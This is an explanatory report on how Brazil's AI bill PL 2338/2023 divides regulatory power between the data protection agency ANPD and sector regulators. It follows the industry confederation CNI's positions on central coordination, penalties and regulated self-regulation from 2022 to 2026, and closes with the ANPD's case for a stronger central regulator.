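# Brazil's National Confederation of Industry (CNI) on who should regulate AI under bill PL 2338/2023

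## How the bill divides power over AI

PL 2338/2023 is a bill (*projeto de lei*, or PL) for a general law on artificial intelligence in Brazil. It sorts AI systems by risk, and would ban a few uses and place extra duties on "high-risk" systems, whose use can seriously harm people's rights or safety. Fines could reach R$50 million per infringement. The Senate approved the bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, in March 2025. Brazil already has separate regulators for health products, telecoms, aviation and banking, all of which oversee companies that use AI. It also has a data protection regulator, the ANPD, which covers every industry. Much of the argument over the bill is about how these bodies should share the work of regulating AI.

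The National Confederation of Industry (Confederação Nacional da Indústria, CNI) represents Brazilian industrial employers before Congress and the government. It wants sector bodies to regulate AI and a central body to coordinate them. CNI is made up of state federations of employers' unions, and some of the companies it represents already answer to a sector regulator. Medical device makers, for example, answer to the health regulator, Anvisa. Christina Aires, a CNI lawyer, spoke for its president, Ricardo Alban, at a Senate hearing on self-regulation on 4 September 2024, according to the official timeline in Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*.

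### The single authority of 2023

The original bill, *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023), left the choice of a "competent authority" to the Executive (art. 32) and made that authority the central body for applying the law (art. 33). The authority would write the implementing rules, inspect companies and punish them, including with fines (art. 36). It could also reclassify a system whose risk a supplier had rated too low (art. 13) and add new uses to the high-risk list (art. 18), and it would receive reports of serious incidents (art. 31).

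Sector regulators had a much smaller part. The central authority had to consult the relevant one before changing the risk list, and it had to keep a permanent forum with all of them (art. 34). If a sector regulator ran a "sandbox", a trial with relaxed rules for a new product, the central authority would receive notice and could comment. Pacheco's bill let sector regulators keep the powers they hold under their own laws, but its chapter on supervision gave them no power to write rules under the new AI law or to fine anyone for breaking it.

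### From one authority to a system

Senator Eduardo Gomes, rapporteur of the Senate's temporary committee on AI, moved away from this model during 2024. According to ANPD (2024), his draft of 24 April brought sector bodies such as Anatel (telecoms) and the Central Bank into a hybrid system under a coordinating authority, which the Executive would still choose. The ANPD proposed itself for that role. By 18 June the committee's consolidated draft named the ANPD as coordinator, as DataGuidance's *Brazil* (2024) reported. The committee approved a later version on 5 December, and the full Senate approved it on 10 December, with four senators recording votes against.

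Article numbers from here on follow Gomes's *Complementação de Voto*, the text he gave the committee on 3 December 2024. Two days later the committee accepted one more amendment, on the regulation of online content, and the plenary then adjusted the wording of article 44, so the numbering in the final Senate text may differ slightly.

Article 45 creates the National System for AI Regulation and Governance, or SIA. It has four parts:

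- the ANPD, as "competent authority" and coordinator;
- the sector authorities;
- a council for regulatory cooperation, the CRIA;
- a committee of experts and scientists, the CECIA.

The CRIA is a forum that produces guidelines, suggests actions and commissions debate (art. 53), while the CECIA offers technical and scientific guidance (art. 54). The bill does not expressly give either body the power to issue binding rules or to punish. Nor does it name the sector authorities that belong to the system. The President's government would choose them by decree (art. 45, § 2).

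Senator Laércio Oliveira proposed adding three representatives of employers' confederations such as CNI to the SIA. Gomes refused, arguing that the SIA coordinates public bodies and does not represent sectors of society.

### What the ANPD gets

Two items of article 46 give the ANPD power to make rules for the whole country. Item II lets it issue binding general norms on three procedural subjects: what companies must publish about their use of AI, how they carry out an algorithmic impact assessment (a documented study of a system's likely effects on people), and how they report serious incidents. The ANPD must write these norms in collaboration with the other members of the SIA. Item III, which is far broader, lets the ANPD issue general rules on AI in support of the sector bodies, which write the specific ones. It does not limit the rules to listed subjects or expressly require the ANPD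 to collaborate.

Article 46 does not define the boundary between general and specific rules. This affects how much sector authorities can decide, because they must follow the ANPD's general rules when they write their own (art. 48). A general rule requiring companies to test high-risk systems for bias would leave a sector authority plenty of room to set the details, but very little if it also specified the test, the threshold and the timetable.

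The ANPD's other large power is its residual competence, which gives it full power to make rules, inspect and punish where an economic activity has no specific sector regulator. This provision appears in nearly the same words in article 46 (item V) and article 47. Senators Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus wanted to delete both provisions, arguing that they overlapped and concentrated too much power in one body. Gomes recorded their amendments as partly accepted, "to express" that the provisions filled a gap and did not overlap with anyone's powers, but both provisions stayed in.

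Under the Senate's design, the ANPD is both a "residual regulator", which fills the gaps between sector authorities, and the body that sets parameters those authorities must follow. These roles are hard to reconcile legally, because a body that only fills gaps has no reason to bind other regulators. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota tecnica Sistema nacional de governanca e regulacao de IA* (2025) examines how the two roles fit together and whether "residual regulator" is a legal concept at all.

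The ANPD also has other powers that extend to regulated sectors. It may audit high-risk systems, or order an audit, whenever it needs to check compliance (art. 49), and the article does not limit this power to activities without a regulator. It receives anonymous complaints (art. 46). For general-purpose AI, meaning models that other companies build into many different products, it approves codes of conduct and decides, in collaboration with the rest of the SIA, when lighter duties are enough (art. 33).

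### What the sector authorities keep

Under article 48, each sector authority regulates AI, inspects its use and punishes violations within its existing legal remit. It writes the specific rules, including those for high-risk uses, and supervises the safeguards that companies adopt. It can also settle cases with companies. Under article 45, one aim of the whole system is to strengthen these powers "in harmony" with the ANPD's general powers.

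Sector authorities would have a much larger role than in Pacheco's 2023 bill, in which they were mainly to be consulted. Among the smaller changes, companies would report serious incidents to the sector authority (art. 42) rather than the central one. Sector authorities would also approve the codes of good practice that companies in their field draw up, and inform the ANPD (art. 40).

### Two systems, step by step

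The comparison below covers two products. Anvisa regulates the first, software that helps hospital doctors read scans. The second ranks job applicants for employers of every kind, an activity with no regulator of its own. Pacheco listed both uses as high-risk in the 2023 bill (art. 17), and the comparison treats them the same way.

| Step | Diagnostic software | Recruitment software |
|---|---|---|
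| Detailed rules | Anvisa, within the ANPD's general rules (art. 48) | ANPD (arts. 46 and 47) |
| Criteria for the impact assessment | ANPD in general, Anvisa in detail (art. 25) | ANPD |
| Public database of high-risk systems | ANPD, with Anvisa's collaboration (art. 44) | ANPD |
| Report of a serious incident | Company reports to Anvisa, which can order remedies (art. 42) | ANPD, by residual competence |
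| Audit or investigation | Anvisa (art. 48), the ANPD (art. 49), or both jointly (art. 51) | ANPD |
| Penalty | Anvisa (art. 48), under a procedure that the ANPD writes (art. 50) | ANPD |

The recruitment column is simple: one body does everything, much as in the 2023 bill. The diagnostic column is where trouble could start.

The company has to keep its impact assessment up to date for as long as the system is in use. Article 25 has the ANPD set the frequency of updates, and the next paragraph of the article has Anvisa regulate the same frequency. Article 26 then has the ANPD set general parameters for it in collaboration with the rest of the SIA. The two agencies' powers also overlap on lighter assessments, since Anvisa decides when the requirements can be relaxed (art. 25) and the ANPD decides when a simplified version is enough (art. 26). The bill probably means for the ANPD to set a general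 framework and Anvisa to work within it, but the company would have to wait for both.

If the software starts to miss tumours after an update, the company must tell Anvisa, but the duty to report serious incidents begins only once Anvisa has set a deadline and defined what counts as serious (art. 42). Article 25 separately requires companies to notify the sector authority at once of unexpected and relevant risks to people's rights. Article 42 mentions only the sector authority, so it identifies no recipient for reports about the recruitment tool, and the ANPD has to step in through article 47.

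The 2023 version of the bill made penalties "applicable by the competent authority". Gomes kept the list of penalties but removed that phrase, which could allow Anvisa to impose them under its own powers in article 48. The ANPD still sets the procedure and criteria for penalties. If it fears irreparable harm, it may also take preventive measures before a case ends, including a fine to force compliance (art. 50). This power is not limited to unregulated sectors, so Anvisa and the ANPD could both act against the same software at the same time. The main tools for preventing conflict are the coordination agreements that the ANPD may sign with other SIA members under article 46.

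Even the recruitment example is uncertain. Hiring probably has no regulator, because article 58 has the SIA's members draw up guidelines for protecting workers "in cooperation with" the Ministry of Labour, which treats the ministry as an outside partner. But the ministry inspects workplaces, so one could argue that it is the regulator, and the Executive's decree would settle the point. The same doubt will arise wherever a public body supervises part of an activity without being its regulator.

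### The constitutional problem and the government's own bill

Under art. 61 of Brazil's Constitution, only the President may propose laws that create or organise bodies of the federal administration. A senator proposed PL 2338/2023, and its chapter on the SIA creates a council and a committee and gives new duties to the ANPD and other executive bodies. Opponents could ask the courts to strike down that chapter on this ground alone. The Supreme Court has held that the President's signature does not cure this defect.

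The government therefore sent Congress its own bill, PL 6237/2025, in December 2025. Because the President is its author, the objection does not apply to it. The bill also adds a council, the CBIA, which is not in the Senate text and which the senators never debated. It provides for committees alongside the council and revises the ANPD's role to fit, so the ANPD would share the central role in the system with the CBIA.

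Provisional Measure 1.317 of 17 September 2025, a presidential act with immediate force of law, turned the National Data Protection Authority into the National Data Protection Agency, keeping the initials ANPD. The new status puts the ANPD on a similar legal footing to Anatel and Anvisa, which matters because it is supposed to coordinate them. The Senate text predates the change and uses the former name.

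### Where the two bills stand

The Chamber has moved slowly. Its president, Hugo Motta, set up a special committee in April 2025 by *Ato da Presidência* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025). Luísa Canziani chairs the committee and Aguinaldo Ribeiro is its rapporteur. The committee planned public hearings for June to September 2025, the first on concepts of AI and models of regulation (Câmara dos Deputados, *Plano de Trabalho*, 2025).

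A vote seemed close in June 2026, but Motta postponed it on 9 June. Lins (2026) reports in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that he said the Chamber's text was unfinished and needed prior talks with the Senate. Ribeiro was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (2026). The talks matter because if the Chamber amends the bill, it goes back to the Senate, which can accept the changes or restore its own wording. In July the vote was postponed again, until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

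PL 2338/2023 was still under discussion in the Chamber on 1 October 2026, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). PL 6237/2025, like other bills from the President, starts in the Chamber and still needs the approval of both houses. Neither bill will lapse when the current legislature ends in early 2027, because the Chamber's rules exempt bills from the Senate or the President. Ribeiro, or a successor, will have to choose between the Senate's version of the SIA and the government's in the report, or combine them.

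## What CNI wants from the central authority and the sector regulators

CNI supports the Senate's version of the SIA, with reservations. Its own fullest proposal, from August 2025, would go further by limiting the central authority to coordination. The two differ mainly on the ANPD's power to issue general rules and to regulate activities that no sector regulator covers. In four statements between 2022 and 2026, CNI did not object to the ANPD by name.

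### From no new authority to a coordinator

PL 2338/2023 began as the work of a committee of jurists that the Senate set up in 2022. On 30 June of that year, CNI sent the committee a technical note, *Diretrizes para o Projeto de Lei 21/2020 que trata de Inteligência Artificial* (2022), named after an earlier AI bill. One of the note's 21 recommendations was to avoid creating new authorities to govern AI. CNI gave no reason, though it also asked the jurists to take account of existing legal requirements and avoid overlapping them. It did not say which existing body should take charge, or whether AI needed a central regulator. It wanted the law to set minimum standards and each sector to work out the details, a model it calls regulated self-regulation.

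The jurists' text only partly met CNI's request. It did not require a new authority, but it concentrated power in whichever body the government chose.

By the Senate hearing of 4 September 2024, Gomes had already brought the sector authorities into the system and named the ANPD as coordinator. Christina Aires, CNI's lawyer, spent most of her ten minutes on innovation and the scope of the law, and turned to the regulators last (transcript in Senado Federal, *22ª Reunião*, 2024). She worried that a sector authority and a central one would regulate the same thing. To prevent this, she proposed the "principle of speciality", under which the matter goes to the body with the most specialised knowledge or the technical capacity. She said that the United States, which also has sector agencies, follows this principle.

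Lawyers more often use the phrase for conflicts between rules, where a specific rule prevails over a general one. On that reading, the ANPD and Anvisa could both regulate hospital software, and Anvisa's rules would prevail where the two conflict. Aires made a bigger demand by applying the principle to the bodies that write the rules, which implies that the ANPD should not regulate hospital software at all.

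Aires may have wanted to extend the principle to activities that have no regulator. Her sentence is hard to follow in the transcript, but she describes the most specialised agency as also regulating "those unregulated sectors". On that reading, such an activity would go to the agency that knew most about it, rather than automatically to the ANPD.

CNI set out its position in more detail the following year. Rodrigo Pastl Pontes, its manager for digital transformation, was a guest at the Chamber special committee's hearing of 12 August 2025 on national competitiveness, which Abinee's *Agenda do Congresso Nacional* (2025), a bulletin from the electrical and electronics industry association, announced. In his slides, *Considerações Competitividade e Ecossistema* (Pastl Pontes, 2025), he proposed that:

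- the central authority should only coordinate;
- the sector bodies with the most specialisation or technical competence should make technical rules and inspect companies;
- sector rules should be able to prevail over general ones;
- companies should not face duplicate penalties or conflicting regulation.

He also asked for flexibility for AI built into products that other rules already cover.

By this point CNI had accepted that there would be a central authority and was concerned with limiting its power. Its proposals use both versions of the speciality principle, since one proposal assigns work to the most specialised bodies and another settles conflicts between rules.

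### The 2026 agenda

The *Agenda Legislativa da Indústria 2026* (CNI, 2026), CNI's annual list of the bills that matter most to industry, places PL 2338/2023 among its 15 top priorities. AI was also on the 2025 priority list, according to Congresso em Foco's *Setor industrial apresenta prioridades ao Congresso na agenda de 2025*. CNI marks its position on the bill as "convergent with reservations", meaning it supports the bill but wants changes.

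CNI's comments on the regulators are mostly positive. It calls the Senate text more balanced than the original and less restrictive, bureaucratic and "excessively centralised". It lists wider powers for the sector authorities and fewer overlapping rules among the main improvements.

CNI also wants the law to forbid overlapping sanctions and guarantee a second level of appeal. It wants regulators to give companies notice and a chance to correct their conduct before punishing them.

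CNI has softened its position on the list of high-risk uses as well. In 2024 Aires wanted the list to be exhaustive, which would have stopped regulators from adding to it. Gomes kept it open, partly because a closed list would give an unfair advantage to companies whose risky uses were not on it, but he required regulators to justify new entries. CNI now asks for objective and transparent criteria for adding systems to the list and removing them.

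The 2026 agenda does not repeat the demands that the central authority should only coordinate and that sector rules should prevail. CNI may have dropped them, or it may have left them out of a one-page summary. The agenda is the more formal document, because 153 industry organisations helped to choose its priorities and CNI's board deliberated on them. The slides are more specific, but they are one manager's presentation to one hearing. Judging by the agenda, CNI could probably accept the Senate's division of powers if it won its changes on penalties, though it would still prefer a weaker central authority.

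These documents hardly mention the ANPD. In 2022 CNI cited the data protection law as a model for liability and trade secrets, but did not discuss the ANPD, which enforces it. Aires and Pastl Pontes both referred to a "central authority", although the texts under debate already named the ANPD. In the 2026 agenda CNI names the ANPD as coordinator and describes its general rules and residual competence without criticism.

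Aires told the Senate that some industrial systems only connect one machine to another and handle no personal data. CNI could use this point to question why a data protection agency should oversee such systems, but Aires used it only to argue that the law should not burden them.

CNI does not comment on the government's own bill, PL 6237/2025, in any of the four statements. Three of them predate the bill, and the agenda's entry on AI does not mention it. CNI's view of the CBIA, the new council in that bill, is therefore unclear.

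### Why CNI prefers sector regulators

CNI bases its case on expertise, cost, overlap and competition, but these arguments do not all lead to the same conclusion. Aires made most of the case in the last minute or so of her speech.

Expertise is the strongest reason for letting sector bodies write technical rules. Aires called AI "very granular", meaning that the right safeguards depend on the type of system, its use, the size of the company and who is developing it. She wanted the law to set general duties for high-risk systems and leave the detail to sector regulation. CNI also defends specialised regulators outside AI. In the 2026 agenda it opposes PEC 42/2024, a proposed constitutional amendment that would let the Chamber supervise regulatory agencies, because political control could make their technical rules less effective. But the expertise argument applies only to questions that need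 sector knowledge. Anvisa is the obvious body to decide how to test diagnostic software, but the format of an incident report takes little medical knowledge and could be the same in every industry.

Aires doubted a single authority would have the "hands" or the money to regulate everyone, and thought trying would breach the principles of efficient and economical administration. She gave no figures for staff or budgets. Her objection fits the 2023 bill better than the draft under discussion that day, which already spread the work among existing regulators. It still has some force against the ANPD's residual competence, which would require it to cover every activity that has no regulator of its own.

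CNI has raised overlap between regulators in all four statements. Pastl Pontes listed it among eight problems with the bill, saying the division of powers between the central authority and the sector bodies was unclear. He warned that competing regulations would discourage companies from coming to Brazil. His slides cite no articles of the bill, but the Senate text does contain such overlaps, including the shared powers of the ANPD and Anvisa over impact assessments.

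The competition argument is harder to reconcile with the rest of CNI's position. Aires said that regulated sectors disliked the prospect of different bodies or different rules governing what is ultimately the same solution. For example, if a bank and a retailer buy the same fraud-detection system and the Central Bank's rules for it are stricter than the ANPD's, the bank bears a cost that the retailer avoids. A common rule would be the most direct remedy, but CNI's 2025 proposal would allow each sector to depart from common rules. Pastl Pontes asked for "regulatory symmetry" in the same slides but did not explain how it would fit with those departures.

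### CNI's part in the 2024 delay

The Senate committee had planned to vote on the bill in July 2024 but did not do so until December. In a November opinion article for Brasil de Fato, Jonas Valente and Helena Martins blamed the delay on lobbying by technology companies and CNI, and on resistance from the right and far right. They cited no document or witness for CNI's role. Valente is a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute and Martins a professor at the Federal University of Ceará. Both belong to Diracom, a group that campaigns on communication rights, and they supported the bill but wanted a stricter law.

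A Brasil de Fato news report the following month also named CNI, Google and Meta as sources of resistance to the bill. It attributed the postponement to a decision by the committee's chair, Senator Carlos Viana, and did not say that CNI had persuaded him.

Aires told the September hearing that CNI viewed the pause very favourably and had used the time for technical discussions with every sector of industry. This does not show that CNI caused the delay.

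The delay does not explain the larger role of the sector authorities either, because Gomes had brought them into the system by April 2024, before the July vote fell through. Valente and Martins wrote that CNI had joined the technology companies in criticizing the bill's obligations and had also tried to remove protections for workers. They did not mention the division of powers among CNI's complaints.

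The text moved closer to CNI's position during the pause. The version of 28 November added simplified rules for innovation in industry, an area where Aires had asked for "regulatory flexibility" in September. She noted then that another speaker at the hearing had made the same request, so the change can't be attributed to CNI alone. The SIA would write the simplified rules (art. 1, § 2), so the regulators would also have to decide who qualifies.

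Laércio Oliveira's amendment 150, which was rejected, would also have given business a place among the regulators by reserving three seats in the SIA for employers. CNI would have been an obvious candidate for a seat, but Gomes's report does not link it to the amendment.

In its 2026 entry on AI, CNI does not ask for seats in the SIA. A few pages earlier, in its entry on an industrial policy bill, it calls for more industry representation in the bodies that would design and monitor that policy. The contrast suggests that SIA seats were not a priority for CNI by then.

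### What the Senate text already grants

The table sets CNI's demands against the Senate text.

| CNI's demand | What the Senate text provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No new AI authorities (2022) | An existing body coordinates existing regulators. The new council and committee have no express power to bind or punish | Largely met |
| Sector bodies make technical rules and inspect (2025) | They do both, and can also punish (art. 48). The ANPD can audit high-risk systems too (art. 49) | Largely met |
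| The centre only coordinates (2025) | The ANPD also makes rules, audits and punishes | Not met |
| Sector rules can prevail over general ones (2025) | Sector authorities must follow the ANPD's general rules (art. 48) | Not met |
| The most specialised body takes unregulated activities (2024, on one reading) | The ANPD takes them (arts. 46 and 47) | Not met |
| No overlapping sanctions (2025 and 2026) | Coordination agreements may help, but the Senate refused a ban | Not met |
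| Second appeal, and notice before punishment (2026) | The ANPD writes the procedure for penalties (art. 50) and could include both | CNI wants the law to guarantee them |

Before the Senate voted, Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed in amendment 173 that penalties for the same conduct should not accumulate. Gomes rejected the amendment, noting that he had already dealt with the idea when he examined four earlier ones.

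CNI has not defined the overlap it wants to forbid. Suppose diagnostic software leaks patients' scans. Anvisa and the ANPD might both fine the company under the AI law for the same failure. A ban on that would only require the agencies to decide which of them acts. But the ANPD could also fine the company under the data protection law, which it already enforces. If CNI's ban also covered that fine, the AI bill would reduce a power the ANPD has today.

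The request for a second appeal also leaves open who would hear it. Art. 4 defines the SIA as a system without hierarchical subordination among its members, so it would be odd to appeal an Anvisa penalty to the ANPD. The simplest solution would be for each agency to review its own penalties at a higher level.

### General rules and residual competence

Changing the penalties would not remove the main structural difference between the Senate text and CNI's 2025 proposal, which is whether a sector regulator's rule can prevail over the ANPD's. Suppose the ANPD required every company to test its high-risk systems for bias once a year, but Anvisa required a new test of diagnostic software only after an update. Under the Senate text, Anvisa would have to apply the yearly test. Under CNI's proposal, Anvisa's rule could prevail, and the software's makers would have to test again only after an update.

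Because art. 4 establishes no hierarchy, the ANPD cannot give Anvisa orders as a superior could. But art. 48 still requires Anvisa to follow general rules, so art. 4 does not settle this in CNI's favour.

It is not entirely clear from CNI's proposals what would replace the ANPD's power. If the central authority only coordinates, it writes no general rules for sector rules to prevail over. The "general rules" could be the provisions of the law itself, but then a regulator could override an Act of Congress, which would be much harder to defend. CNI may have meant the second demand as a fallback, so that if the ANPD must write general rules, sector authorities would be free to depart from them.

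The residual competence matters more directly to CNI because some of the companies it represents have no obvious sector regulator, so the ANPD would regulate their use of AI. Stronger sector authorities would do little to help these companies. Much of the AI in a factory would probably fall outside the high-risk category and avoid the heaviest duties, but a system that ranks job applicants would count as high-risk.

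Senators Marcos Rogério, Portinho and Mecias de Jesus tried to remove this power. Gomes kept it but reworded art. 47 to list the sector authorities' powers.

The principle of speciality might not settle which body should regulate a given system. For recruitment software, the most specialised body could be the Ministry of Labour, which knows about employment, or the ANPD, which knows about the personal data that such software uses. CNI has not said who would choose between them.

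## CNI's case for self-regulation under legal limits

CNI wants companies to write some of the detailed rules themselves. Under the regulated self-regulation that CNI proposed in its 2022 note, each sector would turn the law's minimum standards into codes that it could update as the technology changed. The minimum standards would be compulsory for high-risk systems and voluntary for the rest. CNI said the codes could also lead to audits of companies' processes, which would build trust in the market.

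Suppose a camera system stops a factory press when a worker's hand comes too close. Under CNI's model, the law would require companies to test high-risk systems, and the industry's code would set the method and timetable. Under pure self-regulation, the industry would also decide whether to test the system at all. Under ordinary regulation, an agency would set the test and fine companies that skipped it.

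The 2022 note is unclear about who would check that companies follow the code. It mentions inspection alongside the sector's detailed standards, so CNI may have meant the industry to inspect itself. By 2025, CNI wanted public sector bodies to inspect companies.

The model also depends on which systems count as high-risk, because nothing is compulsory for the rest. Companies would often classify their own systems first, through a documented self-assessment described in *Privacidade em Pauta*, a guide to the bill from FIEMG, the industry federation of Minas Gerais. The Senate text makes this assessment optional (art. 12), although the ANPD can reclassify a system in collaboration with the sector authorities.

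Data Privacy Brasil, a digital rights group, asks the Chamber to make the assessment compulsory in its *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025). It argues that companies need the assessment to know whether they must also carry out a full impact assessment. This would suit CNI's 2022 model, since a compulsory minimum does little good if companies never check whether it applies to them.

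CNI has since moved towards lighter rules. In its 2025 slides, *Considerações Competitividade e Ecossistema*, it proposed excluding low-risk and medium-risk systems from the law and reducing requirements such as impact assessments. Most industrial AI would then be subject only to self-regulation and any other laws that already cover it.

### Why CNI prefers codes to detailed law

Aires, CNI's lawyer, told the September 2024 hearing that the uses of AI sometimes change weekly (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2024) and that a law covering everything could not keep up. She wanted the bill to state more explicitly when regulated self-regulation would apply.

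Rodrigo Ferreira, the data protection officer of Brazil's mint, had made a similar point at an earlier hearing, warning that a detailed rule could stop making sense within a year, before the law took effect (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2023). But he wanted sector regulators to write the detailed rules because they can revise them without going back to Congress. Rapid change is a good reason to keep technical detail out of the law, but it doesn't settle whether companies or regulators should write that detail.

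Aires's point that duties should vary by company and use also favours codes, because companies usually know their own systems better than a regulator does. But the Senate text already allows some of this variety without codes. Sector authorities can relax or waive duties according to a company's role in the supply chain (art. 18), and must set different criteria for small businesses and startups that help develop Brazil's technology industry (art. 67).

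Her most distinctive argument was that self-regulation lets companies and regulators learn from each other. Companies would bring questions as the technology changed, regulators would raise their concerns, and the two would adjust the rules case by case. An ordinary public consultation also gathers companies' views, but it usually ends once the regulator has written the rule. A self-regulatory code could keep the discussion going if the regulator stayed involved after approving it.

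### Codes and associations in the Senate text

The Senate text lets any "AI agent", meaning a person or organisation that develops, distributes or uses AI, write a code of good practice alone or through an association (art. 40). A code can set technical standards, security measures, sector-specific duties and complaint procedures. Whoever writes one must consider how likely and serious the risks are, and how the system might affect vulnerable groups.

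AI agents can also form private non-profit associations to regulate themselves (art. 41). Membership is voluntary. An association can:

- set technical criteria for its members' systems;
- adapt the law's governance requirements to its members' circumstances;
- adopt international standards and certification models;
- receive information about risks from members or anyone else with an interest;
- decide when to ask regulators for urgent measures.

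Its criteria must comply with the law and the SIA's binding rules. Members may not share commercially sensitive information or restrict competition.

When sector authorities approve codes, they must follow the ANPD's general rules for reviewing, publishing and updating them. The bill does not require anyone to license or supervise the associations, and it does not say that they need approval for technical criteria they issue outside a code. Public control over self-regulation therefore depends mainly on the review of codes and regulators' ordinary power to inspect companies.

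Joining a code may reduce a company's penalty, though the bill does not fix by how much, and it leaves the company's legal duties unchanged. Authorities can treat membership as a sign of good faith and must take it into account when they impose penalties (art. 40). They must also consider whether the company has a good-practice policy and has effectively implemented a code of ethics (art. 50).

At the 2024 hearing, Matthew Reisman of the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a data policy organisation with offices in Washington and London, also wanted good governance to count in a company's favour during enforcement.

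Developers of general-purpose AI benefit more clearly from codes, because they can use them to demonstrate compliance with their duties (art. 30). The bill has no such provision for sector codes. A manufacturer could therefore follow an approved code exactly and still have to prove separately that it had obeyed the law. Giving sector codes the same effect would make them more attractive to industry but would also make a weak code more dangerous.

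### Sandboxes and certification

In its 2025 slides, CNI listed self-regulation, regulatory sandboxes and certification as tools suited to new technologies. The Senate text already has sector authorities promote all three (art. 48).

CNI supported sandboxes in 2022 for testing innovative high-risk systems. It also proposed policy prototyping, in which the government tries out alternative rules and compares their effects before choosing one.

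Under the Senate text, the ANPD and the sector authorities must promote sandboxes and can authorise them for companies that apply (art. 55). They can suspend their own rules for a participant while it tests a product for a limited period before launch. Small companies, startups and research institutions get priority (art. 56). Participants remain liable for any harm they cause to others (art. 57). A sandbox gives companies less independence than a code does, because the authority can restrict or stop the trial.

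Reisman complained that the draft then under discussion gave companies little incentive to use sandboxes. The Senate text allows but does not require authorities to lower regulatory costs for small companies and research institutions that qualify.

The ANPD and the sector authorities can accredit specialist bodies to certify companies that meet the required governance standards (art. 34). The ANPD would publish a register of these bodies, and regulators would keep monitoring them. The accredited bodies could carry out the audits CNI suggested in 2022, and might be more credible than an industry association inspecting its own members. But the bill does not require members of a code to seek certification or say that a certificate protects them from penalties.

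### A safety code for factory cameras

The camera system on the factory press shows how a code might work. If the cameras also record which workers break safety rules, and managers use those records in performance reviews, the system is high-risk because article 14 covers AI that evaluates workers' behaviour.

If the cameras only stopped the press to protect workers' hands, the system might not be high-risk. Article 14 lists safety devices for critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity networks, but most factories are not critical infrastructure. Regulators could add factory safety systems to the list (art. 15). Until they did, CNI's 2022 model would make minimum standards compulsory only if the cameras also graded workers. Otherwise, the standards would be voluntary. Other laws on physical safety would apply in both cases (art. 43).

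The camera makers and several factory owners form an association and draft a code. The code requires tests in poor light and with workers wearing gloves, and a new test whenever someone moves a camera or updates the software. It also gives workers a way to complain.

The association then needs approval, probably from the ANPD, because factories may have no sector authority. If the ANPD fully reviewed every change, the code could take as long to update as an ordinary regulation, and CNI's argument about speed would be much weaker.

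A factory that joins the code must still assess the system's impact, document its safety tests and take steps to prevent discrimination. The code gives it a practical way to meet some of these duties.

A year later, the factory moves a camera to make room for a new machine and skips the test. The camera misses a worker's hand, and the press injures her. Once the reporting rules are in effect, the factory must report the accident to the regulator, which can order the factory to fix the problem (art. 42). The association can ask the regulator to act urgently. It could also expel the factory if its own rules allowed it, but the bill does not require an association to discipline its members.

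The regulator cannot fine the factory merely for breaking the code, because article 50 sets penalties for breaches of the law. It would have to show, for example, that the factory had not documented proper safety tests, which article 18 requires. The code could help show what proper testing meant. The factory could point to its membership as a sign of good faith, but it would struggle to argue that it had implemented the code effectively. Repairing the system promptly would probably help the factory more.

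The worker could still claim compensation. The judge would have to shift the burden of proof to the factory if the way the system works made the case too hard for the worker to prove (art. 37).

### Objections and replies

Self-regulation may be hard to enforce. A member of the public from Rondônia asked the 2024 hearing how the bill would make self-regulation and good practice effective. Aires replied that self-regulation would bring regulators closer to the way companies use AI, which might help them fight abuse much better than an inflexible law could. That could help regulators find problems, but the reply doesn't explain what would happen to a company that ignored its code.

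A better reply is that the regulators keep all their powers over companies that join, so they can still fine a member for breaking the law even if the association is weak. But only the association would enforce promises that go beyond the law, and a weak one might not do so. Regulators could prevent much of this problem by refusing to approve codes that lack independent audits and penalties for members. The bill neither requires nor forbids this.

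Companies also have an interest in writing easy rules for themselves. Camera makers might agree on a test that all their products already pass, or large companies might choose one that smaller rivals cannot afford. CNI answers that the law would set the minimum and regulators would learn from the companies. The Senate text adds approval by a regulator and a ban on restricting competition.

These safeguards work only if the regulator can recognise a bad test. Aires's doubts about a single authority's staff and money apply here too, because an overstretched authority would struggle to review codes properly. Abraão Balbino e Silva, an executive at the telecoms regulator Anatel, told the 2023 hearing that an effective regulator needs autonomy, time and technically capable staff. An established sector regulator is more likely to have these, but many factories would have no such regulator to review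 their code.

Workers and consumers would have little say in the codes. The right to form an association under article 41 belongs to AI agents, so a trade union could not insist on joining the association that wrote the factory code. The bill also does not require anyone to consult workers before a code is approved. By contrast, it requires public participation and a chance for affected businesses to comment before the list of high-risk systems is changed (art. 16).

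CNI did not address this problem in its 2022 note, at the 2024 hearing or in its 2025 slides. A code cannot remove rights that the law gives to individuals, which partly answers the problem. People affected by a high-risk system can ask for an explanation, challenge a decision and seek human review (art. 6). These rights would help a worker the cameras had wrongly marked as careless, but they would not give her a say in how the factory tests the cameras.

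Others have proposed giving the public a larger role. At the 2023 hearing, Miriam Wimmer, a director of the ANPD, called for a consultative council so that different sectors of society could take part in decisions on AI. Data Privacy Brasil wants public participation in impact assessments to be compulsory unless the ANPD simplifies or waives it. This could let workers comment on the factory's cameras, but not on the industry's code. The group's proposals on codes cover data sharing between systems and would not change the rules on associations.

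Under the Senate text, the ANPD sets the general procedure for reviewing codes, so it could require sector authorities to consult workers and consumers before approving one. Companies would still write the first draft, but they would have to answer objections from the people the code is meant to protect.

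## The case for a stronger centre, and where the two sides part

The ANPD itself made the fullest case for a powerful central regulator, in its comments on Gomes's draft of April 2024. It supported the draft's hybrid system, which it traced to its own 2023 analysis of the bill. But the amendments in ANPD's *PL 2338* (2024) would have given the central regulator most of the power.

### What the ANPD asked for

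The ANPD wanted the central authority to be the only body that could impose penalties under the AI law. If its powers over an AI system overlapped with another public body's, the central authority's would prevail. It would also have the final say within the administration on what the law meant, how far its own powers went and what to do in cases the law had not foreseen.

The central authority would have to consult sector regulators before making rules for their sectors or imposing the heaviest penalties, such as suspending an AI system, but it would not need their agreement.

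One reason was that if a single body interpreted the law, people's rights would not vary by industry and companies could predict how the law would apply to them. The ANPD thought itself suited to the job because data protection already covers both government and business. It also wanted guarantees of independence, including fixed terms for directors, since the coordinator would have to regulate the government's own use of AI.

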